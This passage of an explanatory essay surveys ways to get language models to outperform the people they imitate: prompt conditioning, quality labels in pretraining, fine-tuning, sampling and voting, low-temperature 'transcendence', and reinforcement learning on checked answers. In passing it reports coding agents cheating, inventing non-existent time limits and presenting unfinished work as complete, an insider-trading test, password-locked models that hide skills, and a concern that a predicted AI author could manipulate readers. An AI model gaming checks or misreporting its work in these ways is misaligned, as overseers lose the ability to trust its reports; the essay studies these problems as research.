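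The essay describes one person's experience, often with agents run for long periods on unusually difficult tasks. The author says ordinary interactive programming probably shows fewer of these problems. In many of the examples, it was unclear how much of the failure came from misalignment rather than a lack of ability. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5, partly because it could handle longer contexts, but the author saw it cheat more. Anthropic has since released newer models, and the author gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. The author was less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to judge.

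Anthropic's own assessment was more favourable. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the same period, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. The essay's author, who hadn't used that model, guessed that it was only somewhat better, partly because Anthropic's reports on the two Opus models had also sounded reassuring. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a model can improve on every measured dimension and still oversell its work on tasks that are hard to measure.

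*Alignment will happen by default* raises a more general challenge. The essay discusses an experiment on whether a model would carry out an insider trade. The rate of misbehaviour was close to 0% when the system prompt strongly discouraged the trade and close to 100% when it strongly encouraged it. The essay concludes that the model was trying to balance being helpful against avoiding harm, and did as people wished once it knew what they wanted. If so, more capable models should need less explanation.

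In terms of the Codex definition, this argument denies that the model could tell what people wanted before they told it. If that is right, the insider trade was a misunderstanding, not misalignment. The argument is weaker where people have already made their wishes clear. Codex wrote more bugs even when a comment asked for correct code. When a Redwood Research author told agents to be thorough, they invented excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. A warning not to bring in existing bugs only partly protected the agents that Sun and colleagues tested.

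## Getting better outputs than the average demonstrator

A model's demonstrators are the people whose work it learned to imitate. A model that only predicts text writes about as well as the typical demonstrator who would have produced its context. Developers can get better work by changing the context so that the model predicts better work, changing the mix of work it learns from, choosing among its attempts, or rewarding it for correct answers.

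### How far a better context can go

In the example with careful and careless programmers, who put bugs in 10% and 50% of their functions, no context can lower the forecast bug rate below the careful programmer's 10%. Ten clean functions in the context raise the odds that the author is careful to about 357 to 1, which lowers the forecast from 30% to 0.997 × 0.10 + 0.003 × 0.50, or about 10.1%.

Testing several attempts can reduce bugs more than good context alone. Suppose the model has good context and writes the function three times, each attempt has an independent 10% chance of a bug, and a perfect test picks out a correct version if there is one. All three attempts fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Without helpful context, if each attempt has a 30% chance of a bug, all three fail 2.7% of the time, which is still below the 10% bug rate of a single attempt with good context.

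These figures depend on some generous assumptions. The 10% limit assumes that the context reveals only which type of author is writing, and that the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. The 0.1% assumes that the test is always correct and that attempts fail independently. Independence is a poor assumption when problems differ in difficulty. If Codex had had the same 28.8% chance of solving every HumanEval problem on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Chen and colleagues found that ten attempts solved 46.8%, because extra attempts add little on problems that Codex almost always or almost never solves.

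### A header that promises correct work

The simplest form of conditioning is a line implying that good work follows. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an open code model of that name, tested a prompt that gave the file name `solutions/solution_1.py`, followed by the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". This raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 33.6% to 40.8%, or about 12 more problems out of 164.

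StarCoder's developers had noticed that the model sometimes returned an empty solution, such as `pass` or a comment telling the reader to insert code. Files labeled as correct implementations are seldom left blank, so part of the gain may come from problems the model would otherwise have skipped. The developers had also tried a few prefixes, and picking the best one on the same benchmark tends to overstate its benefit. The prefix made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, a closely related model. CodeGen-16B-Mono couldn't use the file name, and the rest of the prefix lowered its score to 28.1%. A prefix like this is worth trying, but it should be tested on the model that will use it.

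Good examples have a better record, both with Codex and with the recent coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested.

### Quality labels in the training data

A header can help a base model only if similar headers came before good work in its training data. Developers can ensure this by labelling the data. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a program to score each sentence or line of code and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained models with 124 million parameters on the labelled text, then started each output with the "good" marker. The models could therefore learn from bad text without imitating it when generating their own. The "good" marker resembles an expert persona, except that it always preceded high-scoring text in the training data.

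The researchers tried this with three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and following PEP 8, the Python style guide. A classifier scored toxicity by estimating the probability that a text is offensive. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with labels. The same classifier supplied the labels, so some of the improvement may be specific to its judgements.

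Labelling text from the start of training worked better than adding feedback later. For personal details, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for a model that received feedback only in the second half of training. Discarding low-scoring text also worked well. It produced better PEP 8 style than labelling did, and it was the only feedback method that matched ordinary training on HumanEval when models had 100 attempts per problem. The code labels concerned style, so there was little reason to expect them to make programs more correct.

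In principle, a label can lead a model to write code without bugs, which evidence about the author can't. Suppose every function in the training data were labeled with whether it had passed a perfect test. An ideal predictor asked for a function that passed would write no bugs, because the label describes the function and not its author. If the test missed one bug in five, about 2% of the careful author's passing functions would still contain a bug (0.02 out of 0.92). A real network falls short because it has to work out which program would pass the test, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

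Labels can also name a source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and omitted the domain for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. Users could then request a source by starting the prompt with a domain. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with the domain of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with the domain of the message board 4chan.

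The benefit was much smaller across ten benchmarks, where each prompt also contained five solved examples. Suitable web addresses, including invented ones such as factquizmaster.com, raised the labelled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the standard model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. The solved examples had probably already shown the model what kind of text to write. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so a gain of half a point could be due to chance.

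Quality labels can also speed up learning. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) labelled documents with a score for educational value. With finely graded scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Rounding the same scores to three levels removed the benefit. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites a related finding that marking junk documents lets a model use its capacity more efficiently. But Fan and colleagues tested their models with the label left blank, so the experiment does not show whether requesting a high score improves answers. Requesting a higher score than the data contains would risk over-optimisation, where text scores highly without being of high quality.

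### Fine-tuning on correct work

Training a model further on correct work raises the share of good authors it has learned from, so users no longer need a special prompt. Chen and colleagues made Codex-S this way, and it beat Codex by almost nine points on HumanEval.

About 10,000 of the training problems came from programming contests and interview preparation sites. The researchers made roughly 40,000 more from functions in open-source projects. They ran each project's automatic tests, recorded what each function received and returned, and used those records to test solutions. Next, they had Codex attempt every problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved, judging them ambiguous or too hard. Codex-S was therefore trained on problems that Codex could already solve at least occasionally, which probably made it more reliable without teaching it much new.

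The extra training changed both the correctness and the kind of code the model learned from. Files on GitHub contain classes, scripts and settings as well as functions, and the researchers said they added the training to bring the data closer to the standalone functions in HumanEval. Training another version on equally tidy functions with bugs in them would have shown how much of the gain came from correct code.

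Today's demonstrators are often stronger models. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared several of them as teachers for command-line agents. Training loss, which measured how easily the student could imitate a teacher, was a poor predictor of how well the student later performed. The paper argues that a teacher is more useful when it does things the student doesn't already do, such as observing its surroundings systematically.

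A model can also learn from its own solutions. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on varied solutions it had written to programming contest problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Variety makes it more likely that at least one attempt at a hard problem succeeds, which gives the model a correct solution to learn from. With four attempts per problem, the largest and most consistent gain came from raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, while the model planned its approach.

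### Sampling several answers and choosing one

A user can ask a model for several answers and keep the best without retraining it. The result depends on how the user chooses. When Chen and colleagues took 100 samples per problem from Codex-S and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5% of HumanEval problems. They solved 77.5% when they chose with the benchmark's own tests. That figure is an upper bound, because they used the same tests to select and grade the programs.

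Choosing programs by average log-probability worked better than choosing by total log-probability, which could do slightly worse than choosing at random. The total probably favours short programs, since each additional token lowers it.

APPS, a set of contest problems, is a more realistic test. Each problem description includes three example inputs with their correct outputs, which anyone attempting the problem can use as tests. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex and kept those that passed all three. They then graded the remaining programs on separate hidden tests.

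| How the answer was chosen | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, with no selection | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| One program that passes the three examples | 22.8% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Any correct program among the 1,000 | 25.0% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Three examples are a weak test, but they recovered most of the possible gain at every level. The main obstacle on the harder problems was that Codex almost never wrote a correct program, even in 1,000 attempts.

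If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that small increases in p therefore help greatly on hard problems. With 100 attempts, doubling p from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success from 39% to 63%. If the model already solves a problem half the time, at least one of 100 attempts is practically certain to succeed, so raising p makes little difference.

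More attempts help only if they differ. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. According to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a central family of current methods samples several answers and then compares, filters or combines them. Most applications still use a single temperature, but the best temperature varies between questions, and the paper cites evidence that spreading samples over a range of temperatures can work better.

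When no test is available, you can take a majority vote among several answers. If three independent answers are each right 70% of the time, at least two are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. The gain depends on independence, because if the three answers always share the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. With two options and three independent answers that are each right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 21.6% of the time.

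Repeated answers from one model are likely to share some mistakes. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested groups of small, inexpensive models that discussed questions. Discussion improved their judgement more than combining their separate answers did, but only when the models came from different families.

### When an imitator beats every demonstrator

A form of voting can also take place inside a single model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model trained only to imitate can outperform the best of its demonstrators. They proved that a perfect imitator can't do so if every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question and the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. Its score is then the average of the demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the best score.

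Lowering the temperature can make a model outperform the average demonstrator it imitates. Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most probable move, which is the best one because the players' mistakes are spread across six moves.

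The researchers tested this by training small models on records of human chess games from Lichess, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators.

Zhang and colleagues analysed games played by the 1000-rated model. Compared with ordinary sampling, the near-zero temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders. They attribute the 1500-rated model's failure to a lack of variety, arguing that random errors may account for the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500 but not the gap between those rated 1500 and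 2000. Players in the higher-rated data varied less in the moves they chose from common positions, although three models are too few to establish the cause.

This result qualifies the 10% limit in the programming example. If careful authors make occasional, unrelated mistakes, the correct function is the most probable one, and a low temperature could bring the bug rate below 10%. But if most authors make the same mistake, as on the questions in TruthfulQA, a low temperature leads the model to make it every time. Programs are also longer than chess moves, and choosing the most probable token at every step doesn't always produce the most probable program.

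In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform every demonstrator. They invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, created artificial experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In the denoising test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

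Abreu and colleagues use the term selection for the case where different experts know different subjects. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates them faithfully is right about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, in both fields. If both write equally about everything, the model is right only 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can beat both of two experts only if, on balance, the expert who writes more about a question is the one more likely to be right about it. In their experiments, models became nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew.

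This is the same process as conditioning on an author. The model uses the subject of the question to determine whose answer to predict, so it can outperform every individual across all subjects combined without outperforming the best specialist in any one of them.

Generalisation, the remaining way, produces answers that no demonstrator knew. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that place. A model with 1 billion parameters combined such facts correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised this to more than 60%. Some expert could answer each step, so the task changed from generalisation to selection.

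### Rewarding checked answers

Reinforcement learning on checked answers makes the benefit of selection permanent. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference, and training makes solutions with matching answers more likely. The same method can teach a model to judge solutions by rewarding it for correctly labeling each one right or wrong. In the paper's experiments, learning to judge solutions also improved the model's own reasoning.

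The reward in reinforcement learning doesn't depend on resembling anyone's work, so the demonstrators' skill doesn't limit the model's. Zhang and colleagues contrast their imitation-trained chess models with AlphaZero, which learned through reinforcement learning by playing against itself and far surpassed Stockfish, the leading engine at the time.

The limits come from the reward and from the model's own attempts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri, 2026) starts from the premise that reinforcement learning can teach a model only what its reward can detect. Agnihotri trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, several times, changing only the reward. One reward came from a language model that estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the answer key. About a hundred labelled examples were enough to calibrate those estimates. Training with this judge improved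 the small model's reasoning, as measured against reference answers. Random rewards produced a statistically insignificant gain of only 0.65 points, so the improvement came from the judge's information and not from extra training alone.

A good judge therefore lets the method work on problems with no answer key. But it can't reward a correct solution the model never writes, which is why reinforcement learning sometimes failed to recover the skills of the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained.

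Developers can also apply this idea before a model becomes an assistant. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It compared several possible continuations of a text for quality, factual accuracy or safety, and trained the model to favour the better ones over whatever came next in the original document.

### The assurance that imitation provides

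A model that imitates typical, trusted people produces output they might well have written, so a user has some idea what to expect even from work that is hard to check. Asking for better work weakens that assurance, by an amount that depends on how rare the requested quality is.

Suppose trusted people would write something harmful in one answer out of a million, and a model imitates them exactly. If a user takes 100 samples and picks the best, the chance that it is harmful is at most 1 in 10,000, because it can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is. The same limit applies if the user instead asks for a level of quality found in one answer out of 100, even if every harmful answer has that quality. But if only one answer in a million has the requested quality, all of those answers could be harmful, so the limit gives no protection. Researchers working on formal bounds for imitators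 are trying to make such guarantees precise.

When a model is asked for higher quality than its training data contains, it has to extrapolate, and it may predict a different kind of author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) illustrates this with chess. An exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022.

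Bayes' rule shows how much the requested quality can change a model's prediction of who wrote a document. Suppose AI systems write 1% of all documents, and a brilliant solution appears in 1 in 100 AI documents but only 1 in 100,000 human ones. A model asked for a brilliant solution should then put the probability of an AI author at about 91%. If the requested quality is one that AI systems and people reach equally often, the probability stays at 1%.

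Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predicted AI could try to manipulate its readers. The model would only need to give some probability to such an AI existing and predict what it might write. It wouldn't need to be dangerous itself or to have seen such an AI. The model always gives some probability to one already existing, so by this argument any condition less likely than that is unsafe, however carefully the user words it.

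The argument concerns an idealised predictor, and the evidence that real models behave this way is weak. In one sample, GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer", but the researchers acknowledge that the model's later training may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI. Another pair of samples shows a more ordinary effect of prompting. Under the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model at least appeared to attempt one.

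One proposed remedy is to ask for less. A user could try increasingly demanding prompts, measure the quality of the results, and stop where it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious request makes the model more likely to write as an unusual author without producing better work.

Many tasks, such as writing a proof, have results that can be checked directly, and then it doesn't matter which author the model was imitating. Hubinger and colleagues considered machine-checked proofs but doubted that they would help much. They argued that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI can be formally verified, and that any checker may have weaknesses, especially if people also read the output.

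The reply is convincing for mathematics and for functions with a complete specification, which are common enough to matter. It is weaker for ordinary software, where vulnerable code can pass every functional test. Strategic advice or a research plan may have no test at all, so users have to rely on knowing what kind of process produced the answer.

Reinforcement learning also gives up the assurance, because a model trained on rewards no longer writes what typical people would write, even after a modest request. Its output can have whatever flaws the reward didn't penalize. In the Redwood Research essay, for example, agents presented unfinished work as complete.
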